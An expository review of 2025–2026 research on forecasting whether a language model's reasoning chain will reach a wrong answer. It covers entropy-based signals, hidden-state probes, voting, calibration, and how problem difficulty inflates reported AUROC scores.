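Thoria and colleagues tested how much of a chain is needed to predict failure. They trained a logistic regression on ten features, the mean and maximum of each of the five measures, and repeated this for six prefixes, from 128 to 2,048 tokens, and for the whole chain. The models ranged from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tasks covered mathematics, science and programming.

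They propose that models fail in two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and a prefix of the chain predicts failure better than the whole chain does. Under persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, and predictions keep improving as the forecaster is given more of the chain. The table shows one example of each, scored by PR-AUC.

| Model and task | First 128 tokens | First 256 | First 512 | First 1,024 | Whole chain |
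|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, programming (committed) | 0.420 | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics (persistent) | 0.376 | 0.462 | 0.516 | 0.537 | 0.545 |

Thoria and colleagues classified 14 of 23 model–dataset pairs as committed and nine as persistent. They predicted that the best prefix would beat the whole chain in every committed pair but in no persistent pair. The prediction held in all 14 committed pairs and six of the nine persistent ones. In the other three, the best prefix beat the whole chain by only about 0.002.

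The 20 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a pair counted as committed only if a prefix had already beaten the whole chain. All 14 committed pairs were therefore bound to fit the prediction. With six prefixes to try, one is also likely to beat the whole chain by chance. If every prefix were exactly as good as the whole chain and their errors were independent, at least one would beat it 98% of the time. The prefixes overlap, so the true figure is lower, and Thoria and colleagues required some statistical support before calling a pair committed. But the average advantage of the best prefix in committed pairs was only 0.013.

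Thoria and colleagues also split one pair, Gemma4-31B on competition mathematics, into four levels of difficulty and counted each level as a separate pair. Without that split, the prediction held in 17 of 20 pairs.

They left out ten other pairs. Four used questions from a law-school admission test, which they excluded as outside the scope of the study, although those pairs would also have failed their other criteria. The rest were as follows:

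| Excluded pair | Reason |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, school mathematics | Only 1.1% of attempts failed |
| Qwen3.5-9B, competition mathematics | 14.6% failed, and AUROC was 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 63.4% failed, and AUROC was 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, science | Only 18 usable chains, with four failures |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | No usable chains |
| Qwen3.5-9B, programming | Too few usable failures |

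Excluding pairs with almost no failures is reasonable, but two of these exclusions were partly due to a low AUROC, meaning the signals did not work on those models. Someone choosing a forecaster for a new model would want to know how often the signals fail.

The decline after an early peak could come from averaging and doesn't have to mean that the model has committed to anything. The features for the whole chain replace the early averages instead of adding to them, so thousands of ordinary tokens dilute a burst of uncertainty in the first 256. A forecaster that kept the early features and added later ones might do better than one that used only the early features or only the whole-chain features.

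The prefix results are forecasts when the chain is longer than the prefix. But Thoria and colleagues used one attempt per question, so their classifier may have learned to recognise difficult questions from how a model begins its answer.

### Why voting misses some failures

If a model takes the same wrong approach each time, a vote among several attempts won't reveal the error. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 had to name the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. It answered "American" in four of five attempts and "Canadian", the correct answer, in the other. A user who trusted answers with 80% agreement would have accepted the wrong one.

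But the attempts contradicted each other about who the actor was. Xu and colleagues used a program to look for contradictions in reasoning between the attempts and combined the result with the level of agreement. On older models such as GPT-3.5, the combination detected wrong answers better than agreement alone, raising the F1 score by an average of 5.1 points.

Thoria and colleagues tested voting with 15 attempts at each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among the attempts predicted failure better than the token probabilities of one attempt, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 compared with 0.42. Combining the two raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, depending on the model, but none of these gains was individually statistically significant.

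The test provides little evidence that voting works worse for committed failures. Gemma4-31B, the example of committed failure, got 43 questions wrong with a single attempt, but the vote was wrong on only 20. Voting failed on 10.2% of questions for Gemma and 12.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, an example of persistent failure. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in ability, but many of Gemma's failures evidently did not repeat across attempts. An early signal of failure in one chain doesn't establish that the next chain will fail the same way.

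### The shape of uncertainty over a chain

Two chains can have the same average entropy even if entropy falls faster in one than in the other. Suppose the average entropy in successive quarters is 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 in one chain, and 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in another. Both chains average 0.35, but the slope of the best-fitting line is −0.16 per quarter in the first and −0.04 in the second.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), presented at the ICML conference, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues used such patterns to predict whether an answer was right. They calculated five values for each chain: the average uncertainty in the first quarter, middle half and last quarter, the slope, and how closely a straight line fitted the data. They did this for token entropy and two other kinds of uncertainty, one of which requires the model's weights. They measured each kind both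 for the next token and for the model's eventual answer, which gave 30 features.

The table gives the AUROC for finished chains on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

| Model | GSM8K, all features | GSM8K, token entropy only | ProntoQA, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
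| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The best result, 0.807, comes from the smallest model, and the same features were close to useless for that model on ProntoQA. Each model wrote only one chain per problem, so some of the features' predictive power may come from how hard each problem is.

Grünefeld and colleagues also forecast outcomes from prefixes, with an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K after 300 tokens. That is almost as good as the best result for finished chains, but the solution to a school-level problem may be complete or nearly complete by then. The result doesn't show that 300 tokens would be enough to forecast the outcome of a 20,000-token chain.

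Wrong chains generally had higher uncertainty throughout, and their uncertainty fell less as they went on. *ERR+* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models, where average entropy declined in correct chains and stayed high in wrong ones. How closely the decline follows a straight line is a less dependable sign, because correct chains were closer to a straight line in Llama 3.1 but wrong chains were closer in the reasoning models.

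One of Grünefeld and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to interpret a single peak in uncertainty. Qwen3 was asked how much more likely one outcome of a die roll was than another. It correctly calculated probabilities of 50% and 25%, but then chose to report their ratio, 200%, instead of the expected difference, 25%. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the local average at that choice, but the highest peaks were at the start of the chain and at the heading of the final answer, where nothing had gone wrong.

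Zhao measured uncertainty about the answer instead of the next token. After each step, he sampled five completions and calculated the entropy of their answers. In the problem about Janet's eggs, for example, five completions might answer as follows:

| After step | Answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 18, 82, 82, 9 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 82 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 18, 18, 18, 82, 82 | 0.67 |
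| 4 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 0 |

Uncertainty, measured as entropy, can fall over a whole chain but rise at one step, such as step 3. Zhao found that chains without such a rise were correct 93.2% of the time on the full GSM8K test, compared with 81.7% for chains with one. On competition mathematics, accuracy was 63.7% without a rise and 30.4% with one. In the 300-problem pilot, the total fall in entropy had almost no correlation with correctness, partly because entropy also fell quickly in some chains that settled on a wrong answer.

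Thoria and colleagues, by contrast, found that the amount of uncertainty was more informative than its shape. These findings could both be true, because a model can give one answer a high probability even when there are many likely ways to word the next sentence.

Zhao's method evaluates finished chains and requires extra sampling, which uses about 1,500 tokens per question. In the pilot, the link remained after he adjusted for chain length and rough measures of difficulty. But he also ranked answers by estimated reliability and averaged the error over every possible cut-off. On that measure, trusting shorter chains did as well as his method, and voting among three or five attempts sometimes did slightly better.

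Longer chains may not show the steady decline that Zhao looked for. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applied a similar measure to Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 100 problems. Uncertainty about the answer stayed high while the model explored and then dropped abruptly, so a long period without progress can be normal in such a chain.

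## Warning signs in the model's hidden states

A model computes its token probabilities from the hidden state in its last layer, so the hidden states contain all the information in the probabilities and possibly more. Researchers look for this extra information with probes, which, once trained, need almost no extra compute to run alongside the model.

### Building a probe

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a typical recipe. Each model wrote one chain, at temperature 0, for each of 100 competition mathematics problems. The researchers labelled a chain 1 if its answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. They recorded the hidden state h at the chain's last token in several layers, and rescaled each number in it to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fitted a logistic regression:

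P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w holds the probe's weights and b is a constant. Both are fitted to make the observed labels probable, with a penalty for large weights. Without the penalty, the probe could memorise its training data. The hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers, so with 100 chains some set of weights will almost always separate the chains labelled right from those labelled wrong, even if the labels are random.

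Only results on new problems are informative. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly trained the probe on four fifths of the 100 problems and tested it on the rest. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 in these tests but 0.72 on 200 new problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.81, so estimates from 100 problems are also noisy.

A probe's training labels determine what it learns. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found that 60.6% of a small model's answers to school-level word problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would largely learn which chains run long.

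In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied single hidden states from a chain into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled each state by whether that answer was right. Linear probes predicted the label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5 7B. But a chain that ends in a wrong answer can still contain states that lead to the right one, so these probes do not predict whether the chain's final answer will be right.

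Studies disagree about which layer gives the best predictions. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) got their best results mostly from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, while Yuan and colleagues found the strongest signal 70% to 85% of the way up. Subhnil and colleagues found that layer 23 of 36 was best in both of their Qwen3 models, but most neighbouring layers did about as well. How researchers choose the layer matters more than which one they choose, because picking the best of 30 layers by their scores on the test problems inflates the result.

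Whether the probe forecasts a failure or detects one depends on which token's hidden state it reads. The hidden state reflects only the problem at the last token of the prompt, but a finished answer by the end of the chain. Reading it just before the final answer line can also be too late for a forecast. Kirin checked 1,557 answers to logic questions and found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by then.

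Next, the researcher has to keep all attempts at one problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the probe can learn to recognise a problem and its usual outcome. Subhnil and colleagues tried splitting by problem and by chain. When they split by chain, 97.6% of the test chains shared a problem with a training chain. Compared with splitting by problem, this barely changed the AUROC for the 4B model (0.817 instead of 0.814), but it raised their estimate of how much more often the probe missed one kind of failure than another from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

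The last step is calibration, which adjusts the scores so that, for example, about 70% of attempts with a score of 70% succeed. Platt scaling replaces a raw score s with 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + c))), where a and c are fitted on a separate set of attempts. This leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as a is positive, because the attempts stay in the same order.

A probe calibrated at one success rate can give misleading probabilities at another. Afzal and colleagues trained their probe on equal numbers of right and wrong chains, although Llama solved only 22% of their olympiad problems. A 60% chance of success in the balanced set corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. At the 22% success rate, those odds would fall to 1.5 × 0.22/0.78 = 0.42, or a chance of about 30%.

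### Before the first token

Afzal and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small neural network, can predict a chain's success from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with about 10,000 training chains and 1,000 test chains for each combination of model and problem set. The probe was right 60.0% to 76.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, an older language model that they trained to make the same prediction from the prompt's text, was right 53.5% to 69.1% of the time.

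The probe beat BERT in all six combinations, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. But the researchers appear to have used the test problems to choose each probe's layer, which could explain some of the smaller leads.

Probing later in the chain often did little to improve accuracy. On the olympiad problems, the Llama probe's accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% at the end of the chain, but on a set of algebra questions it rose from 60.0% to 69.4%. None of the chains exceeded 512 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about long reasoning.

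In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. The model answered each problem five times, and the probe predicted whether the most common answer would be right. The table gives the AUROC for two probes and two classifiers that used only the question, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems.

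| Reasoning effort | Most common answer right | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Words in the question | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer, plausibly because the outcome then depends more on what happens during the chain. The neural-network probe's score of 0.76 at high effort suggests that some of the information is still present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. But that result may be partly luck, because the same kind of network did much worse than a linear probe when Lugoloobi and colleagues used it to predict the solve rate. At high effort, its predictions correlated with the true rates at only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

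Simple baselines sometimes predict success better than probes do. For Qwen2.5-1.5B answering at temperature 0, question length predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) controls for prompt length on 444 programming tasks by removing its linear effect from the hidden states before training the probe.

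The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for every attempt at a problem, so a probe of it can only estimate how hard the problem is for this model. That estimate is still useful because different problems are hard for models and for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than difficulty ratings based on students' results in a mathematics competition.

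### In the first step

Once the model has started to write, a probe can detect differences between attempts. Yuan and colleagues applied their probe to the hidden state at the end of Qwen2.5-3B's first reasoning step and got an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of the same step. The model's stated confidence was almost the same for wrong chains (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87), and the researchers concluded that the model detects its errors internally without expressing them.

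The evidence for such an early signal is thin. The score of 0.79 comes from 89 chains, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model tested, the score was 0.69 after the first step and 0.85 after the whole chain. The text classifier was also a weak baseline, since it only weighted individual words and ignored their order.

Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same layers four times, on artificial logic questions. His probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of attempts that had not yet stated an answer. It scored 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the model's token probabilities. But a language model that he trained to predict the outcome from the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. Much of the information was therefore also in the text, although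 it took a trained language model to extract it.

Question difficulty explains part of the result. On another 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted success as well as the hidden states did. Kirin compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, and the probe gave the right attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. With so few pairs, the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The signal was strongest in pairs where the wrong attempt reached its answer sooner than the right one, so the probe may partly detect how soon the model will answer.

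Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison, but only with finished chains. They sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and measured, in standard deviations, the gap between the average error scores of right and wrong attempts. In four ordinary models the gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.69, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. In the distilled reasoning model, the wrong attempts had slightly lower error scores than the right ones. This could be chance, since only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts, but comparing attempts at the same problem gives no support for that model's score of 0.85.

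Other studies leave the same question open. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) also reports that a few reasoning tokens are enough to predict the outcome. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies with positive results of this kind do not control for problem difficulty.

### At intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, reconsider it and try again, so one chain can contain several answers for a probe to assess. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each piece and compared it with the correct one. The researchers merged pieces without an answer into the nearest piece that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state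 at the end of each piece.

Most intermediate answers from strong models are right, so a probe could score well by calling every answer right. To prevent this, the researchers weighted right and wrong answers differently in training. They tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The best result was an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Scores were lower on logic questions, such as 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model.

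The probes' probabilities were also fairly accurate. Their expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates across groups of predictions with similar scores, was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and test. The error was higher on unfamiliar problems, rising to 0.25 when Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on school-level word problems and used it on AIME problems.

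These scores measure how well the probe checks an answer the model has just written, which is easier than forecasting. The model can also correct a wrong intermediate answer later. To test for advance warning, the researchers trained probes on earlier paragraphs of each piece, using the distilled 8B Llama model and competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 65% after the first tenth of the paragraphs, 69% at the halfway point, 74% when 95% were done and 79% at the answer itself. Most of the improvement came at the beginning and just before the answer.

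A probe could also succeed early because the model's answer is already fixed. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes recovered the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS well before the end of the chain on general-knowledge questions. On harder science questions, the answer emerged more gradually. These probes predict the model's final answer, but its correctness has to be checked separately.

### A running score along the chain

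One suspicious step is weak evidence that a chain will fail, because the model may correct it or never use it. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each sentence two scores. The step score estimates whether the sentence introduces something false or unsupported. The prefix score estimates whether the reasoning so far rests mainly on false premises. If a model invents a fact in sentence 5 and reasons correctly from it in sentence 6, the step score should drop at sentence 6 while the prefix score stays high.

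One method represents each sentence as a weighted average of its tokens' hidden states. Later tokens get more weight because their hidden states reflect more of the sentence. The weights rise exponentially from the first token to the last, which counts 2.7 times as much. This raised the AUROC for detecting false steps by 0.03 to 0.06 over a plain average of the hidden states for all the text so far.

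The prefix score is cumulative in an indirect way. It isn't a running total like the CUSUM alarm that Duan and colleagues used for loops. A second probe computes it afresh at each sentence from the hidden state, which depends on all the earlier text, and from the current step score. Part of the training ties the two scores together with this penalty, added up over all sentences:

max(0, step − prefix)² × step²

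If the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.3, the difference is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.6² × 0.9² = 0.29. If the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.01, so weak alarms have little effect. There is no penalty if the prefix score is higher than the step score. Training also separately compares the prefix score with labels for every sentence, giving extra weight to the last sentence.

Lu and colleagues found that the prefix score rises quickly after an error but falls only after several correct sentences. They describe this as a property of the model's reasoning. But the training penalty raises prefix scores that are too low without lowering those that are too high, so it may have produced some of this pattern.

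The probes were trained and tested on chains averaging 18 to 32 sentences, with labels from Claude 4.5. The table shows how well the prefix score at the last sentence identified wrong answers.

| Model | Share of answers that were wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 78% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 76% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48% | 88% | 0.92 | 0.91 |

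The 78% accuracy for Llama is only about five percentage points better than calling every answer wrong, which would be right about 73% of the time. The result for the distilled reasoning model is much stronger, but the new method barely improved on plain averaging there. Lu and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier that uses only the text, or compare attempts at the same question.

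The step score was weakest at early warning. It detected only about one in three false steps in the first third of Llama's chains, compared with more than 80% in the last third. About three quarters of its alarms were correct in both parts of the chain. Someone who relied on it to stop a chain soon after the first error would usually stop it too late.

### A test against stronger baselines

Subhnil and colleagues ran a larger and stricter test on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 144,000 chains from each. Their main probe was a small transformer that took the hidden states of all the steps so far as input and predicted whether the final answer would be right. Before testing, they decided that a probe would count as using information from inside the model only if it beat the best method that didn't use hidden states by at least 0.05 AUROC.

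At the end of the chain, the probe scored 0.81 for both models. A classifier using 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead was real but smaller than the required 0.05. A simpler classifier using the same 11 features scored only 0.75 and 0.74, and the probe would have passed against it. A large lead over a text classifier, like the one Yuan and colleagues reported, may therefore be due more to the classifier's weakness than to extra information in the hidden states.

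Some of the probe's success also came from easily measured properties of the problem and the chain. When the researchers removed the effects of chain length, rated difficulty, the source of the problem and the form of the answer, the AUROC fell to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model.

They then used the three failure types they had defined with rollouts to examine which failures the probe missed. They counted a wrong chain as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

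| Type of wrong chain | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (almost never solvable) | 72% | 80% |
| PIT (became unrecoverable partway) | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss (still recoverable at the end) | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. Only 20% of the 4B model's chains and 17% of the 8B model's were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe should give most chains more than a 50% chance of being correct. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but cause more false alarms.

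In the 8B model, a random PIT got a higher success score than a random near miss 76% of the time, even though the near miss was the one the model could still have rescued. Among chains with similar starting solve rates, lengths and difficulty ratings, the probe still missed PITs more often than near misses, by 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model. This may be because a model that has settled on a wrong answer looks much like one that has settled on a right answer, while a near miss still shows signs of uncertainty.

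The hidden states contain information about this difference. A second probe, trained on the solve rates of rollouts, read the same states from the 8B model and gave the PIT the higher score only 40% of the time. The researchers changed several parts of the training at once, so they can't tell whether the new labels caused the reversal. But the reversal shows that a standard probe's score depends on its training as well as on what the model represents.

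No single probe was better at finding the step where a chain became unrecoverable than a rule that always picks the same relative position in the chain. For the 4B model, a probe trained for this task came within two steps of the right one in 46.3% of PITs on average, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and did worse than the rule in all ten runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points for the 4B model, but only under one of two training schemes.

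This negative result has two weaknesses. A software error shifted the positions at which the researchers read the hidden states, and in about half of the chains the state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. The rollout labels are also noisy, which limits the score any method could reach. A better probe might still succeed.

### Why a prefix may not reveal the unrecoverable step

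The mathematical definition of the unrecoverable step also limits how well it can be found while the model is still writing. Subhnil and colleagues define the step using V*, the best solve rate at the current step or any later one in the same chain, so it depends on text the model has not yet written.

Suppose the solve rate is 0.40 after step 4 and 0.08 after step 5. In a fifth of continuations, the model has a new idea at step 6 and its solve rate rises to 0.30. In the rest, it falls to 0.025. Now take two attempts that share the first five steps and both end in a wrong answer:

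| | Solve rate after step 5 | Solve rate after step 6 | V* at step 5 | Was step 5 the unrecoverable step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt with the new idea | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
| Attempt without it | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.08 | Yes |

After step 5, the two attempts have the same text and the same hidden states, so any probe must give them the same score and be wrong about at least one. In general, however much data it is trained on, a probe can recover V* exactly only if V* has zero variance given the prefix, meaning that every wrong chain with that prefix would have the same V*.

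The ordinary solve rate does not have this problem. It is an average over all possible continuations, so the prefix and the model determine it completely, and a probe could in principle estimate it. But the value probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained to do this had an average error of 0.12 for the 4B model, worse than the 0.10 from always predicting zero.

The limit does not explain why their probe failed to find the unrecoverable step, because they ran the probe on finished chains, with all the later steps available. They also did not measure how often V* varies between continuations of the same prefix. A forecaster can avoid the question by estimating the chance that the chain is already unrecoverable, which would be a sensible goal for an alarm anyway.

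### What probes add to cheaper signals

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of detecting wrong answers from Qwen2.5-3B on 200 problems. Their probe scored 0.95, agreement among five attempts scored 0.82, and the model's token probabilities and stated confidence each scored about 0.67. But the probe worked best on this model, and its scores for four other models on new problems ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

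Combining probes with other signals brings smaller gains. When Subhnil and colleagues added their probe's score to the 11 text features, the AUROC rose by 0.034 to 0.041. Kirin used agreement among several finished answers to decide which questions the model should decline to answer, and found that adding his early probe brought no measurable improvement. Probes are therefore most attractive when there is only one attempt to judge, since the model computes the hidden states anyway and each further attempt takes as much computation as the first.

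It is unclear whether probes work better or worse on stronger models. Zhang and colleagues got better results from larger models. Yuan and colleagues got their highest score, 0.98, from Qwen2.5-72B, but this came from cross-validation on 100 problems, and their probes scored lower on the 7B and 14B models than on the 3B model. But in GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe was worse at predicting success in advance when the model reasoned more.

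None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, whose hidden states only their developers can read. OpenAI and Anthropic could train such probes, but outsiders would have to rely on the companies' reports of how well the probes work.

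## Testing a forecaster for difficulty, leakage and transfer

A forecaster with an AUROC of 0.85 may be detecting hard problems, or answers the model has already written, rather than failing attempts. It may also stop working when the problems or the model change. Several 2026 studies tested for these faults, and one researcher found some of them in his own earlier work.

### How recognising hard problems raises the score

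AUROC is based on pairs of one right and one wrong attempt, with half credit for a tie. Some pairs consist of two attempts at the same problem, and the rest combine attempts at different problems. If λ is the share of same-problem pairs, the overall figure is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between

Here "within" is the AUROC for same-problem pairs and "between" is the AUROC for all the others.

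Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two problems and ten attempts at each. The model gets nine attempts right on the easy problem and one right on the hard problem. The forecaster gives every attempt at the easy problem a score of 1 and every attempt at the hard one a score of 0. There are ten right and ten wrong attempts, which make 100 pairs:

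| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | 81 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though the forecaster cannot distinguish between any two attempts at the same problem. In the formula, λ is 0.18, the within part is 0.5 and the between part is 81/82 (0.988), which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

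Pooling can also make a useful forecaster look poor. A forecaster that ranked attempts at the same problem perfectly, but attempts at different problems no better than chance, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59.

In most real tests λ is much smaller. With 50 problems of each kind, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs share a problem, and the forecaster above still scores 0.90. In one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, 99% of the pairs came from different questions. The AUROC was 0.58 for same-question pairs and 0.80 for the others, so the pooled figure was also 0.80. If a study has one attempt per problem, as many probe studies do, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC has no within-problem part.

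When a forecaster compares attempts at different problems, it can benefit from recognising both which problem is harder and which attempt is failing, so a pooled AUROC cannot separate the two abilities. Researchers can separate them by sampling many attempts at each problem and measuring how well the forecaster distinguishes correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. If they have only one attempt per problem, they can still check whether the forecaster beats a baseline that uses only the question.

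### What early signals add to the question

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut used both approaches. The test against a question-only baseline covered 89 mathematics problems and two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. Each model wrote one chain of up to 16,384 tokens per problem. The baseline used the problem's difficulty rating, its topic, five simple counts from its text and the identity of the model. A second classifier used the same information plus 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, which described the model's uncertainty, how quickly its predictions changed and how its hidden states moved.

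Bulut fixed the method and the success criterion in advance, then ran the test once on held-out problems. The early signals raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 for predicting whether a chain would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for this gain was −0.054 to 0.167, which shows no clear improvement but does not rule out a large one.

The interval is wide because the test had only 33 chains. On the 16 from Gemma, the baseline was already perfect, so the early signals could not improve it. On the 17 from Ministral, the early signals raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76, but 17 chains are far too few to show whether that was luck. Bulut also tried to predict whether a model could reliably solve the problem from scratch with 4,096 tokens, and the early signals lowered the AUROC for that outcome by 0.09. Prefixes of other lengths, from 128 to 2,048 tokens, gave no clear gain for either outcome.

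In a much larger dataset, difficulty alone predicted fairly well whether an attempt was right. Bulut scored each of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems by the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This score uses neither the chain nor the wording of the question, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut cites for published probes. On graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts at each by Llama-3.3-70B, the same method had an AUROC of 0.917.

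This score can't be used on a new problem, because it requires already graded attempts. It is also misleading for comparing attempts at the same problem. On the easy problem in the example, each right attempt has eight right answers among the other nine, while the wrong attempt has nine. The wrong attempt therefore always gets the higher score, and the within part is 0 purely because of this arithmetic. The correct baseline for a score with no information about the attempt is still 0.5.

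### David's early-token probe

David reported that a probe could predict success after four tokens of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84. The test used 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard, and two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Each model wrote one chain per problem, at temperature 0 and with a limit of 512 tokens. Predictions from entropy and chain length together never had an AUROC above 0.59.

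Much of that 0.84 could come from telling easy problems from hard ones. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a forecaster that used only each problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. David also tested the probe on each group separately, and after four tokens it scored 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. Those scores are well above chance, but difficulty still varies within each group.

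The 512-token limit is another problem. It cut off 566 of the 1,500 chains, and some of these probably count as wrong only because they were unfinished. The probe may therefore have partly predicted which problems need a long solution.

Bulut repeated the experiment with a public collection of 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Bulut ran the existing text through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states. The pooled test used eight attempts per problem. The within-problem test used all 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers.

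| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the pooled score matched David's, but the probe's average score within problems was close to chance (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). Bulut suggests that the hidden state still reflects the prompt at that point and reflects it less as the model writes more.

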